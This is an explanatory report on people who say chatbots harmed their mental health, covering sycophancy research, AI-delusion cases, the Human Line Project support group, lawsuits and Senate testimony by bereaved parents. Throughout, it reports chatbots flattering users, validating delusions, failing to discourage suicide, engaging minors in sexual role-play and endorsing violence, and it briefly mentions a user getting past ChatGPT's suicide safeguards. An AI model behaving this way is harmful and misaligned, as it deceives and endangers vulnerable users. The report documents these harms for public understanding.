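# People who report harm from chatbots: how they organize and how far they influence AI policy

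## The harms people report and the groups they have formed

Since 2023, people in several countries have said that conversations with a chatbot damaged their mental health, and some families have blamed a chatbot for a relative's death. They have set up support groups, sued AI companies and testified before legislators. A chatbot is a program, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, that answers written or spoken messages in ordinary language. Many people use chatbots for tasks such as homework or coding, while others want a friend, partner or confidant. A chatbot designed or used for companionship is called a companion chatbot, and well-known examples include Replika and Character.AI. Survivors are people who report having come through psychological harm linked to a chatbot, whether they used it for tasks or companionship. Nobody has established the cause in most of their cases.

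### Why a chatbot tends to agree

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from an enormous body of text which words tend to follow which. It builds a reply a fragment at a time, and each fragment depends on the conversation so far, including the model's own earlier replies. A raw model makes a poor assistant, so developers train it further. OpenAI described its method in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company first trains the model on good example answers. It then has the model write responses, scores them, and adjusts the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely. Part of the score can come from users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings.

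People often like agreement, so a model trained to please them can become sycophantic, agreeing with and flattering its users at the expense of truth. This happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version validated users' doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. It concluded that several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had combined to weaken the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI had launched the update after good results in standard tests and a small user trial, even though a few expert testers had said the model felt slightly off.

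It is less clear than that episode suggests how much of the problem comes from human raters. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study for Meta, which sells its own chatbots, examined three large collections of human judgments. In the collection with the strongest effect, raters preferred the more agreeable answer 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time. In the collection with the weakest effect, the two figures were nearly equal. Much of the preference for agreeable answers appeared when the user was right. But on a public site where visitors vote, the more agreeable answer had a 23-point advantage when the user had made an invalid claim about morals or a relationship, a situation close to the conversations survivors describe.

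Memory can also make chatbots more sycophantic. Many chatbots store notes about a user and feed them into later conversations. When Bhattacharjee's team placed a short profile of the user just before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by about seven percentage points on average across 14 models. Long stretches of neutral analytical text lowered it slightly, so length alone does not explain the rise. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) tested three memory systems and found sycophancy rates up to 40% higher than when the model was given the conversation itself. They suspect this is because the notes keep a user's misconception but drop the correction that came with it. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

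These experiments used invented users, and none reproduced weeks of conversation between one person and one chatbot. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, point out that a friend eventually gets tired or irritated and stops, whereas a chatbot can keep generating text indefinitely. They cite press reports of a 47-year-old man with no previous mental illness who spent more than 300 hours talking with a chatbot. They hypothesize that mirrored language, personalized content and sycophancy combine into an "amplification spiral", a phrase they take from people who have been through one. They add that no reported case has established that a chatbot caused a delusion.

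### Four kinds of reported harm

An AI delusion is a fixed false belief that forms or grows during long conversations with a chatbot. Micky Small, a Los Angeles screenwriter in her fifties, first used ChatGPT to outline and workshop screenplays. Bond (2026) reported in *ChatGPT promised to help her find her soulmate. Then it betrayed her* that the conversations changed in the spring of 2025, and that Small spent two months absorbed in them. One April evening she went to the beach for a sunset date with "Aven", supposedly a fellow writer, who never showed up (CBS News, *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up*). Romance is one of four themes that Tong, Gong and Yao (2026) identified in the published cases in *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*. The others are a grand or messianic mission, a belief that the chatbot is conscious or divine, and persecution.

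The chatbot's reported role varies widely across accounts of suicide and self-harm. According to Chatterjee (2026), in *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT*, Sophie Rottenberg, who died at 29, had confided suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT but kept them from her therapist, parents and best friend. The concern in her case is that nobody who might have stepped in knew. In *AI psychosis*, Bryce interviewed a British woman with depression who had got past some of ChatGPT's safeguards when asking about suicide. Bryce wrote that the chatbot never encouraged her but did reflect and reinforce her anguish. Some lawsuits go further and allege active encouragement.

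People can become emotionally dependent on a chatbot without holding any false belief about the world, though some come close to holding one. *Alignment Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a study in which Laestadius and colleagues read 582 Reddit posts by Replika users from 2017 to 2021. Users turned to Replika for comfort, and some told it secrets they had told no human. They also felt that it had its own needs and emotions, which they had to look after.

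People also report sexual or manipulative exchanges between chatbots and minors. Italy's data protection authority acted against Replika in February 2023 because of reports that children could reach sexual content on the app (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*). Megan Garcia, a Florida mother, alleges in her lawsuit that chatbots on Character.AI drew her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, into sexual role-play before he died by suicide in 2024. A single case can involve several of these harms.

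### Delusion, psychosis and a disputed label

Newspapers and campaigners usually call severe cases of AI delusion "AI psychosis", a phrase that is not a recognized diagnosis. The Washington Post (2025) reported that it caught on online much as "brain rot" and "doomscrolling" did.

Clinicians distinguish a delusion, a fixed belief that contrary evidence does not shift, from psychosis, a syndrome in which a serious distortion of reality appears mainly as delusions or hallucinations, often with withdrawal and loss of motivation. A person who has a delusion but no prominent hallucinations and a fairly normal daily life may be diagnosed with delusional disorder. One specialist told Time that the chatbot cases involve "predominantly delusions, not the full gamut of psychosis". Morrin, Deeley and Pollak, in *Playing with the dials of belief*, likewise prefer "AI-associated delusions", because the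 wider symptoms of psychotic disorders are often missing. Tong and colleagues instead think schizophrenia is the closer comparison, because they see bizarre beliefs, dramatic changes in behavior and some social withdrawal, even though hallucinations are uncommon. Both readings rely heavily on press accounts, which rarely include a psychiatric assessment.

The choice of word affects what one expects to happen when a person stops using the chatbot. The Michigan psychiatrist Stephan Taylor told Gavin, in *AI chatbots spark mental health concerns, including psychosis risk*, that some people's delusions faded after they stopped using the chatbot or just put the same question to a different one. Someone who is developing schizophrenia would probably continue to get sicker without the chatbot.

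That second point comes from John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist who treats psychosis and is one of the label's sharper critics. In Harvard Gazette's *What to make of 'AI psychosis'?* (2026), Torous recalled reading the news stories and expecting a wave of patients, which never came. He objects that people apply the label whenever AI is involved at all. With two co-authors, he proposes asking instead what part the chatbot played. It may be a catalyst that sets off symptoms in someone with no history of psychosis, or an amplifier of an existing illness. It may be the object of the delusion, as when a user decides that it is sentient. Or it may be a co-author that helps the user develop a dangerous story. In 2021, a young man broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle intending to kill the Queen, and court records show that a chatbot had reinforced his claim to be an assassin. Torous considers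 the catalyst role very rare and hard to prove from media reports. However, clinics don't see people who recover without visiting one, so the absence of a wave of patients is weaker evidence than it sounds.

Other researchers keep the term but qualify it. Hudon and Stip (2025), in *Delusional Experiences Emerging From AI Chatbot Interactions*, use "AI psychosis" only as a descriptive label. Tong and colleagues prefer "AI-induced psychosis" but insist that they don't mean "induced" as a claim about cause, though the word usually implies one. *AI psychosis is not a new threat* objects that people with psychosis have always worked the technology of the day into their delusions, but it acknowledges one real difference, which is that books and films do not converse.

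Support groups have their own terms, such as "AI delusions" and "spirals", which members use loosely. Michigan Public (2026) found that the terms cover unhealthy attachments and mental health crises as well as breaks with reality. In the narrower sense, a spiral is a period in which chatbot use and delusion reinforce each other.

### Two cases from 2023

Replika's maker, Luka, lets subscribers choose a companion's role, including friend, mentor, partner or spouse. On February 3, 2023, the Italian regulator ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data and gave it 20 days to meet the regulator's requirements or risk a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue. Luka strengthened its age checks and also removed erotic role-play for users in every country, without telling them. Companions that had returned users' advances now replied "let's change the subject". Users wrote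 of heartbreak and sexual rejection, and moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide-prevention hotlines. On March 24, the company offered the old version back to people who had signed up before February.

De Freitas and colleagues counted posts on Replika's Reddit forums. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day to about 141. Posts that mentioned mental health problems rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13% to 0.65% of the total. There was no comparable shift toward negative posts in the same weeks of 2022 or after a later Replika update. The researchers acknowledge that these figures show only a correlation, and they ran separate experiments with imagined scenarios to test cause. They also surveyed 101 users, recruited from the same forums, who felt closer to their Replika than to their best human friend. These volunteers are hardly typical, but the episode still makes it difficult to argue for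 a simple rule, because a regulator acted to protect children and the company's response distressed adults.

The other case was a death, which a Belgian widow described anonymously to the newspaper La Libre in March 2023 in *Without these conversations with the chatbot Eliza (2023)*. Her husband, a health researcher in his thirties with two young children, had become obsessed with climate change over about two years. He had set aside his doctorate, withdrawn from his family and turned to religion. For his last six weeks he talked morning and evening with "Eliza", a chatbot from Chai Research, the company behind the Chai app (The Markup, 2023). La Libre's journalists read the logs and found that Eliza's replies almost always followed his reasoning and never contradicted him. One reply told him that his wife and children were dead. Eventually he raised the idea of sacrificing himself if Eliza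 would look after the planet. When he told the chatbot of his suicidal thoughts, its replies did not discourage him, according to Belga News Agency's *'We will live as one in heaven'*.

His widow said that without Eliza he would still be alive, and a psychiatrist he had seen occasionally agreed. But the claim is hard to prove, because by her own account she had been worried enough a year earlier, before he had used the chatbot, to push him to go to an emergency department. The psychiatrist on duty there saw no reason to keep him. Chai's founder told La Libre that the company was working on safety and that users who expressed suicidal thoughts now received a message pointing them to prevention services. Mathieu Michel, Belgium's state secretary for digitalisation, called the death "a grave precedent" and promised action.

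### Who has organized

In 2023, the Replika users spoke out in their forums and the widow spoke to a newspaper. Survivors and relatives now have organizations. The main one, the Human Line Project, puts members in touch with lawyers and mental health professionals, according to The National's *AI users are reporting spirals into paranoia, delusion and psychosis* (2025). CNN found that many of the people in the project's online chat are relatives. Some describe hospital stays and divorces, which CNN did not independently confirm.

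Bereaved parents, such as Garcia, are fewer but much more visible. Matthew and Maria Raine, a California couple, sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged their son Adam to take his own life. Organizations that bring such suits include the Social Media Victims Law Center, which had already sued social networks over harm to teenagers, and the Tech Justice Law Project, a nonprofit.

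Child-safety and consumer groups work alongside the families and bring staff, surveys and lobbying experience. Common Sense Media, which advises parents on media and technology, found in a 2025 survey that 72% of teenagers had used an AI companion at least once. Advocates have also complained to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, that Replika used misleading claims and manipulative design to lure users into psychological dependency.

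Other users have organized to keep a chatbot as it was. Bryce reported that when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, with cooler replies and fewer errors, so many people objected to losing GPT-4o that the company quickly brought the old model back. Their grief resembles that of the Replika users, and they too say that a company hurt them, but they want something close to the opposite of what most survivors' groups want.

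People attacked by someone who had used a chatbot, and the families of those killed, differ from the other groups because the victims may never have used one themselves. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut in 2025. According to press accounts that Augustin and colleagues gathered, ChatGPT's replies endorsed his idea that a receipt for Chinese food held hidden messages. When his mother grew angry that he had switched off a printer, a reply compared her reaction to that of "someone protecting a surveillance asset". Her estate has sued OpenAI.

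The parties disagree about whether a chatbot can cause a delusion or a suicide in someone who would otherwise have stayed well, or whether it mostly shapes an illness already under way. They also disagree about who is responsible. Kentaro Toyama, a computer scientist on the same Michigan panel as Taylor, argues that companies profit from engagement and so have little reason to discourage overuse, while the companies being sued contest their liability. Parents question why companies are allowed to offer companion chatbots to children at all, and adults who are attached to a chatbot ask why they should lose one that helps them. Two further questions are how much weight lawmakers and companies should give to people who know these harms from experience, and whether the changes those people have sought or won would protect anyone.

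## Survivors and relatives: the support community and its case

Members of the Human Line Project believe that a chatbot can draw a healthy person into a delusion. They say their stories are too similar to be a coincidence, and they blame the companies' design choices. The organization grew out of a crisis in one Quebec family, and much of its public case still rests on that story and that of its first employee, Allan Brooks.

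### From one family's crisis to 400 members

In March 2025, a relative of Etienne Brisson emailed the family to say he had developed a sentient AI capable of love. He had built it on ChatGPT and called it AlisS. The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain* identifies him as Brisson's uncle, an accountant in his fifties. He had no history of mental health problems. Patriquin's *Meet the Quebecer leading the human resistance against AI* (2025) reports that within a week he had stopped speaking to all of the family except Brisson, whom he hoped to recruit to the project. Brisson's mother called the police. The man seemed not to have eaten or slept for days, and they took him to a psychiatric hospital, where he stayed for about three weeks. He kept writing to AlisS from there, and it replied that he had spoken the truth and that it would never leave him. Coleman's *Rise of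 the 12-step program for AI addiction* (2026) repeats a claim that Brisson had delusions himself, but the reporters who interviewed him say it was his relative.

Brisson was 25 and ran a house-painting business. To find out whether this had happened to anyone else, he searched Reddit for people who had described something similar and sent them an online form. The form had questions about whether the user had lost a job or gone to hospital, whether they thought the chatbot was conscious, and how their behavior had changed. He told NPR that he wrote to about 25 people in the first week and got around ten answers, six of which involved a hospitalization or a death (*AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other*, 2026). He went on to contact more than 100 people. He learned from the answers that he was not alone. But they can't be used to estimate how common or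 how severe such cases are, because he had sought out people who were already posting about a crisis, and those with the worst stories had the most reason to reply.

Brooks, a 48-year-old corporate recruiter in Ontario, was one of the people who got the form. He had used ChatGPT for recipes and for advice during his divorce. In May 2025 he asked it for a simple explanation of pi for his son. The conversation moved to number theory and physics, and ChatGPT told him that he was creating a new framework for understanding the world. When he objected that he had never finished high school, it replied that this gave him a unique perspective. Over about three weeks he came to believe that his mathematics could break encryption, that he had found a message from aliens and that the work had made ChatGPT sentient. He stopped eating, saw less of his sons and tried to warn the US National Security Agency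 and the Canadian police.

Nobody answered, which gave him his first real doubts. He then took the claims to Google's chatbot, Gemini, which eventually answered that they were impossible. When he confronted ChatGPT, it replied that none of it was real. Brooks says that he had no earlier mental health problems and that the shame left him with suicidal thoughts. He has since started therapy. He told Patriquin that Brisson was the first person he had talked to who knew exactly what he meant.

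The support group started in 2025 as a chat among four people who had met on Reddit, including Brooks. Another was "Dex" (a pseudonym), whose wife believed she was in contact with spiritual beings inside ChatGPT. When the chat became unwieldy, they moved to Discord, an app that divides conversations into text and voice channels. Harrison Dupré, in *Meet the Group Breaking People Out of AI Delusions*, reported that the group grew from about two dozen active members in July 2025 to nearly 200 late that year. CBS News later counted more than 300, and by July 2026 The Hustle reported about 400. That total includes relatives and a few clinicians and researchers, so it overstates the number of survivors. About 20 people attend the meetings each week.

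### A pattern, a product and people who had been well

Many members began to see a pattern when they recognized their own experience in someone else's account. Chad Nicholls, a software engineer in Ohio, believed that he and ChatGPT were teaching all language models to feel empathy. He had been talking to it from six in the morning until two at night, and had worked on the project for about six months, when he saw Brooks on television describing much the same flattery. James, a New Yorker who goes by his middle name, had spent $900 on a computer to free ChatGPT from OpenAI. A few paragraphs into a New York Times article about Brooks, he realized that it described him too. Both men are now moderators.

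People who meet through one famous story may start to describe their own experiences in the same terms, which would make their accounts more alike than the events were. Their chat logs are better evidence because they date from before the members met. Micky Small, the screenwriter who waited on a beach for a soulmate, gave CBS News hundreds of pages of her chat logs.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of mania or psychosis. However, some people in any group that large will be manic or psychotic in a given week, and the estimate does not separate those who were already ill from those who became ill while using the chatbot. Bryce reported that OpenAI had not disclosed how it detects AI delusions, and that even members of its advisory council on well-being did not know how it had arrived at the number.

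Survivors also blame the product's design. Chad Nicholls complains that the model never gave him any "friction", and Brisson compares chatbots to cults because they can cut users off from their families by persuading the users that they are geniuses. Small points to a change in April 2025, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT could now draw on all of a user's past conversations. She says that many of the people she has met began to spiral then. The timing suggests a link, but the sycophantic GPT-4o update came out in the same month, so it is hard to separate their effects. Neither change can explain the case that started the organization, because Brisson's uncle was in hospital by the end of March.

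A broader version of the design argument has better support. Tom Pollak, a neuropsychiatrist at King's College London, told Bryce that companies control several "dials of belief", including sycophancy, memory and emotional expressiveness. If so, chatbots with different settings should respond differently to the same delusional user. Luke Nicholls, a doctoral researcher at City University of New York, tested five models in conversations that grew steadily more delusional. Grok 4.1, GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro consistently validated the delusions, while GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 were consistently safe and became more careful as the conversations went on. Developers can therefore train a model not to agree with delusions. The user in the test was simulated, though, so the test could not show how the bad replies would affect a person.

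Brooks also cites ChatGPT's own account of its behavior, which is weaker evidence. After his delusion collapsed, he demanded an explanation, and ChatGPT replied that its top priority was keeping the user engaged. But a chatbot has no special access to its maker's intentions, and one that had agreed with Brooks about encryption could just as easily agree that it was designed to keep him hooked.

The group's claim that healthy people are at risk matters most for policy, because warnings aimed at people with a diagnosis would miss them. Its main examples are Brooks, Chad Nicholls and Brisson's uncle. Chad Nicholls disputes the idea that only lonely people or role-players are susceptible. He says he went to ChatGPT for parenting advice, not for companionship or role-play.

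However, people with "no history" of psychosis may have had other diagnoses, used drugs or slept badly. Jim, a 51-year-old sign-maker in the west of England, had never been psychotic before he spent weeks talking to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI. Doctors detained him in a psychiatric unit in April 2025 and now attribute the episode to his chatbot use. But he also had diagnoses of attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and post-traumatic stress disorder, had smoked cannabis from the age of 13 and had briefly been addicted to heroin in his twenties. *You're Not Crazy*, a case report by psychiatrists at the University of California, San Francisco, describes a 26-year-old woman with no known history of psychosis who became delusional during immersive chatbot use. She had slept badly and was taking prescription stimulants, either of which can contribute to psychosis. One mother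 in the support group has a son who was using methamphetamine as well as ChatGPT.

The computer scientist Stevie Chancellor told Scientific American, for its article *Truth, Romance and the Divine*, that AI can set off a downward spiral but does not create the biological conditions that make someone prone to delusions. Survivors could accept that and still have a case, because a person may have such a vulnerability for decades without falling ill. For them, the relevant question is whether they would have stayed well without the chatbot.

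Psychosis most often begins between the late teens and early twenties, a Michigan psychologist told Gavin, but Brooks was 48 when he told his story, Chad Nicholls was 49 and Small was 53. Their ages could mean that something other than the usual illness is at work. They would also fit delusional disorder, which tends to start in middle age. Or they may reflect who joins the community more than who becomes ill, since a 20-year-old with emerging schizophrenia is more likely to be in a clinic, or to still believe the delusions, than to be moderating a Discord server.

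### How the support works

At first almost anyone could join the server. Several people who were still deep in a delusion joined and posted long messages, often written by a chatbot, or argued that their discoveries were real. Others came to defend AI and mock the members. Moderators now meet each applicant on a video call before letting them in.

A new member then writes an introduction about what brought them there. Moderators have found that this helps people quickly see how much their story has in common with the others. Someone who isn't ready to talk can read the introductions for a few days, or sit in on a call with the camera and microphone off. Brooks and Brisson say they have the most success with people who have already begun to doubt. A person who is still certain has to give up the belief and also admit to having been fooled, which Brisson likens to recognizing an abusive relationship.

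Survivors and relatives have separate channels because they often need different things. People who have recently come out of a spiral may want to go over every detail of it, including what the chatbot's invented terms meant and how important they felt. Some still speak of their chatbot with reverence. Hearing this can be painful for someone whose spouse has left or whose child has disappeared. Each group therefore has its own weekly video call, but there is also a general call, and most channels are open to everybody. Dex says that survivors have helped him understand what his wife found in her conversations, but that this raises the hard question of whether he had failed to provide it. Hearing from relatives showed James where he was heading if he didn't stop.

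By 2026 the group held four meetings a week, and members were on the server at all hours. Because a chatbot answers at three in the morning, the group tries to have a person available then too. Much of the conversation has nothing to do with AI. Members post pictures of their pets and dinners, nag each other to go to the gym and meet once a week to make art. James values that people there disagree with him and don't reply at once.

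Supporters use a method called LEAP, which the psychologist Xavier Amador developed for talking to people who have a serious mental illness and don't believe they are ill. It stands for listen, empathize, agree and partner, although The Hustle gives the first word as "learn". The helper listens and repeats back what the person has said without arguing about whether it is true, then acknowledges the feelings behind it. The two find something they agree on, perhaps that the person is exhausted or misses their children, and work on that problem as partners. A relative who uses LEAP never has to say that the chatbot is alive. The early steps can resemble a sycophantic chatbot's behavior because both avoid confrontation, but the chatbot goes on to endorse the belief.

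Relatives may get help from the group even when the person they worry about does not. One retired woman flew to her son's home during his crisis and spent nights at the top of the stairs while he shouted and wept in the basement. Dex texted with her through one of those nights. Another member, Marie, whose mother has formed a close relationship with a chatbot, said it was a relief not to have to keep raising the subject with her husband and friends. Such support is useful whatever caused the son's or the mother's condition.

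### Why a mathematical delusion is easier to disprove

Moderators sort most delusions into scientific ones and spiritual or conspiratorial ones. Brooks has also described a persecutory kind, in which the chatbot takes the user's side in a personal conflict. Scientific delusions can be very persuasive because the chatbot's replies sound expert, but they often involve a claim that somebody can test. For example, if code is supposed to break encryption, somebody can check whether it decrypts anything. Chad Nicholls was trying to build a therapeutic chatbot, but it failed whenever he tested it, and he was left asking why the AI would lie to him.

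Claims about past lives can't be tested in this way. Bond reported that ChatGPT told Small she was 42,000 years old, while in the logs she showed CBS News, it said she was 12,000 or older. Small already believed in past lives and still does, so the chatbot was elaborating on her existing faith. Brooks finds such cases very difficult because religion is a matter of personal belief. "How can you tell someone that they're wrong?" he asked Harrison Dupré. He added that some people are now so deep in a delusion that they no longer need ChatGPT to sustain it.

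Small's own spiral ended because a checkable prediction in the spiritual story failed, although an equally clear failure, the date on the beach, had not stopped her. About a month after the beach, ChatGPT sent her to meet her soulmate at a bookstore an hour and a half from home. She watched the door, and nobody came. Being able to test a claim doesn't guarantee that a person will stop believing it. Brooks says that for every email from someone like Chad Nicholls, he gets another from a person who insists that they were never delusional and really had discovered something.

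### Records, referrals and money

The Human Line Project also collects cases of reported harm outside the Discord server. Its staff and volunteers, about 15 people in late 2025, search forums and send out questionnaires. The organization had more than 240 cases by November 2025 and 376 by April 2026, according to Patriquin and Bryce. CBS News later reported that Brisson had heard from more than 400 people. The cases come from the people affected or from their relatives and friends, and range from money troubles to deaths. The number of cases is separate from the number of members, although the two happen to be close.

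Brisson and his colleagues have told lawmakers in the United States and Canada what they are seeing. They put people in touch with journalists and supply material to researchers, including a Stanford team that studied 19 users' chat logs. They have also discussed a project with the Princeton sociologist Zeynep Tüfekçi. In March 2025 Brisson contacted Meetali Jain, who directs the Tech Justice Law Project. She checked whether he was genuine before they worked together, and he later referred several people to her, including Brooks, who is now suing OpenAI.

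By November 2025, Brisson and his vice-president, Benjamin Dorey, who was 22, had put $65,000 of their savings into the organization and expected to spend another $350,000 on expansion over the following year. Brisson has since said that he can fund it for about another year and a half from the proceeds of his earlier businesses, after which it will need other income. He wants it to become something between a campaign group and a hospital. For now, relying on its two young founders' money keeps it independent of the AI companies but makes its future uncertain.

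### Other groups, and survivors outside North America

Some people who are struggling with chatbots go instead to Internet and Technology Addicts Anonymous (ITAA), a fellowship that began nine years ago for people hooked on games, streaming or social media. One member, speaking to Wired, called the recent arrivals a "new AI wave", Coleman reports. ITAA's *Recovering from AI Addiction* defines the problem as compulsive and harmful use of AI-powered applications, a category that includes image generators and social media feeds. Whether technology addiction is a real condition remains controversial.

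ITAA follows the twelve steps of Alcoholics Anonymous, which begin with members admitting they are powerless over their addiction. Alcoholics Anonymous also has a tradition of taking no position on public controversies. The Human Line Project, by contrast, blames the product and campaigns to change it. A person with an AI delusion might also get little from a program about compulsive use, because someone who thinks they are rescuing a conscious being doesn't see the long hours they spend on it as a habit to break.

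The fellowship holds meetings in eight languages besides English, including Arabic, Polish and Russian. The Human Line Project has members around the world and can also reach people who are not members. Months after leaving the psychiatric unit, Jim found an article about Brisson, and the two spoke by phone. Jim had been wondering whether his breakdown was a freak result of his own troubled past. Brisson told him about hundreds of others, and Jim told his mental health worker, who agreed that his experience matched a growing number of cases. It is unclear whether survivors in other countries have set up comparable organizations.

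### Untested support and a double role

Moderators say they have kept several people from having a breakdown, but nobody appears to have tested this in a clinical evaluation. By its own account, the group does best with people who already have doubts, and some of them would have recovered anyway. Brooks himself got out of his delusion with the help of unanswered emails and a second chatbot, before he had a group to join. A fair test would compare similar people who did and did not get the support, and follow those who dropped out.

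Some members relapse. Brooks has seen people join while "half in it", go back to their chatbot and return days later. Moderators follow up with each of them and make clear they are welcome back. Brisson's uncle knows that AlisS was not sentient, but he told his family that walking away from the connection was hard, and he still used ChatGPT occasionally in late 2025. The woman in the San Francisco case report recovered in hospital on antipsychotic medication. Three months later, after she had stopped taking it, restarted stimulants and continued using chatbots heavily, she became psychotic again. Any of these might have contributed, but peer support could have directly helped only with her chatbot use.

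Her case also points to a risk in the comfort the group offers. Small wants newcomers to "feel like they're not crazy", and Brisson thinks meeting others relieves their shame. The chatbot had used almost the same words to reassure the woman in San Francisco that her delusion was true. Survivors mean that a sane person can come to believe something false, but a newcomer with an undiagnosed psychotic illness could hear a reason not to see a doctor. The moderators say the group is no substitute for professional treatment, and Brisson readily says he is neither a therapist nor a psychiatrist. How much this protects newcomers depends on how well volunteers can spot an emerging illness on a video call.

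The group's members are also not a representative sample of the people who suffer these harms. The group found its first members on Reddit and many later ones through news coverage of Brooks. Screening keeps out people who are still fully convinced, and people who have died can be represented only by their families. Brisson says he collected the stories as a "proof of concept", because the officials and academics he approached knew there was a problem but had no proper research, and regulation can take decades. This is a reasonable way to use the stories, since drug regulators also treat reports of suspected side effects as a reason to investigate without treating the total as a measure of risk.

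The organization's legal work may bias the accounts its members give. Brisson told The Hustle that his first reaction to his uncle's illness was that this would be "the next mass tort", meaning a wave of lawsuits by people who say the same kind of product injured them. Brooks, who moderates the meetings and helps assess new members, is a plaintiff. A frightened newcomer may therefore first hear an explanation of what happened from someone with a stake in blaming the chatbot. Members who are thinking of suing also have a reason to play down drug use or an earlier illness, and company lawyers could argue that members learned their accounts from each other.

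Brisson openly acknowledges the connection. He expects courts to force the first changes in how chatbots behave and governments to follow with binding rules, so he sees the lawsuits as a way to prevent further harm. Moderators say that peer support is now the group's main activity and that they introduce journalists and researchers to members who want to tell their stories. The original chat logs offer some protection against coaching, but they are much less useful for establishing the user's state when the conversation began.

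## Bereaved parents: testimony, lobbying and demands

Most members of the Human Line Project who tell their stories are adults who recovered, whereas the bereaved parents speak for children who died. The parents' simpler case is that companies released products that children confide in and come to love, and that the companies knew this was dangerous or could easily have found out. They expect nothing to change until the law makes releasing such products expensive, because a child who talks to a chatbot for hours is worth money to the company.

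Megan Garcia told senators that the chatbots on Character.AI mirror a child's emotions, remember personal details and seem human. Anyone can observe those features, but the claim that the company chose them to hook children is an allegation. The parents' main evidence about what companies knew concerns OpenAI. Raine (2025), in *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots*, alleged that the company's own systems had flagged his son Adam's messages for self-harm, and that nobody contacted the family. He also cited press reports that OpenAI had squeezed months of safety testing on GPT-4o into one week to beat Google to market. An automatic flag doesn't prove that any employee read the messages, but if the allegation is true, OpenAI could hardly say that it couldn't detect the danger.

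Garcia made the best argument for legal duties in her written answers to senators. Garcia (2025) pointed out that developers already detect and block exchanges that break their content rules or might infringe copyright. She argued that they don't do the same for suicidal conversations because they see no legal risk in them. This would explain the neglect without assuming that anyone wanted children to suffer. But the comparison makes suicidal conversations sound easier to detect than they are, since a teenager may only hint at despair, and the parents' own allies say that chatbots are bad at picking up hints.

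### Three parents under oath

On September 16, 2025, Garcia, Matthew Raine and a mother who used the name Jane Doe testified before the Senate Judiciary Committee's Subcommittee on Crime and Counterterrorism. Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, described the session as US lawmakers' first major hearing on chatbot safety. Three Republican and four Democratic senators attended. The chair, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had invited Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and representatives of other companies, but none appeared.

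Doe, who has since spoken publicly under her own name, Mandi Furniss, testified first. According to the official record, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), she runs a small business in East Texas and has four children. Her autistic son downloaded Character.AI in 2023, when Apple's app store rated it suitable from age 12. Within months, she said, he had stopped eating and washing, lost 20 pounds and begun to harm himself. When she took his phone to look for clues, he attacked her. She eventually found sexual role-play in his chats, and messages telling him that killing his parents would be an understandable response to limits on his screen time. By the hearing, he was living in a residential treatment center.

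Her testimony made it harder to blame parents. She had set screen-time limits and parental controls, and her son had no social media accounts. She said that when the family took him to a psychologist, they were told it was only a chatbot. She also testified that he first harmed himself at the same time as a bot sent messages describing its own self-harm. The timing supports her account, but it can't rule out that he was already in distress and had steered the conversation toward self-harm.

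Furniss also objected to how Character.AI responded when she sued. The company argued that her son had accepted its terms of service at 15. Those terms sent disputes to arbitration, a private process that replaces a court, and capped the company's liability at $100. Several senators took this to mean that the company had offered her $100, and she agreed when Hawley put it that way, but her opening statement had described a cap in a contract. In written answers after the hearing, she reported that the arbitrator had found the clause unenforceable against her son and that the case was back in court after ten months (Doe, 2025). In the meantime, the company had compelled the boy to give a deposition against the advice of his treatment team, then questioned him for no more than ten minutes.

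Garcia, a lawyer, testified that no chatbot had ever told her son Sewell that it wasn't human and that he should talk to a person, and that the platform had no way to alert an adult. She had not been allowed to see his last messages. Her lawyers have read them, but Character.AI claims they are confidential trade secrets.

Raine said he and his wife asked only that OpenAI guarantee that ChatGPT is safe or withdraw GPT-4o at once. No company could honestly give that guarantee for a product with hundreds of millions of users, so in practice he was asking for the withdrawal. He also told the senators that ChatGPT had mentioned suicide to Adam 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam had mentioned it. The total gives an idea of how much they discussed suicide, but it doesn't measure how often ChatGPT encouraged Adam, because a referral to a hotline also mentions suicide, and Raine accepts that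 ChatGPT gave some. The replies that Raine read out are better evidence of encouragement.

### What the experts and senators added

Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media supplied test results, which the parents could not. His group, working with a Stanford Medicine laboratory, set up accounts posing as 14-year-olds. When testers' messages clearly involved suicide or self-harm, Meta's chatbot gave an appropriate crisis response in only about one conversation in five. Torney (2025), in *Written Testimony of Robbie Torney*, added that the Washington Post had reviewed the tests and that others had corroborated many of the results. Meta said it had fixed the problems, but Torney told senators that his researchers were still getting harmful replies the night before the hearing.

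In another test, a user with symptoms of psychosis told ChatGPT, then running GPT-5, about a council of gods that advised her day and night. ChatGPT called the council sacred and assured her that nobody could take her path from her. Members of the Human Line Project would recognize the tone. Tests like these show how a chatbot can respond to a user in trouble, but not how often real teenagers get such replies.

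Torney told senators that his group had found most teenagers had tried AI companions, and that only 37% of parents knew their children were using AI. Senator Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, treated the 37% as the share of parents who knew about the companions. In his written testimony, Torney attributed that figure to a separate 2024 study of generative AI at home and at school. He also counted ChatGPT as a companion whenever somebody uses it for emotional support, so his category is much wider than apps such as Character.AI.

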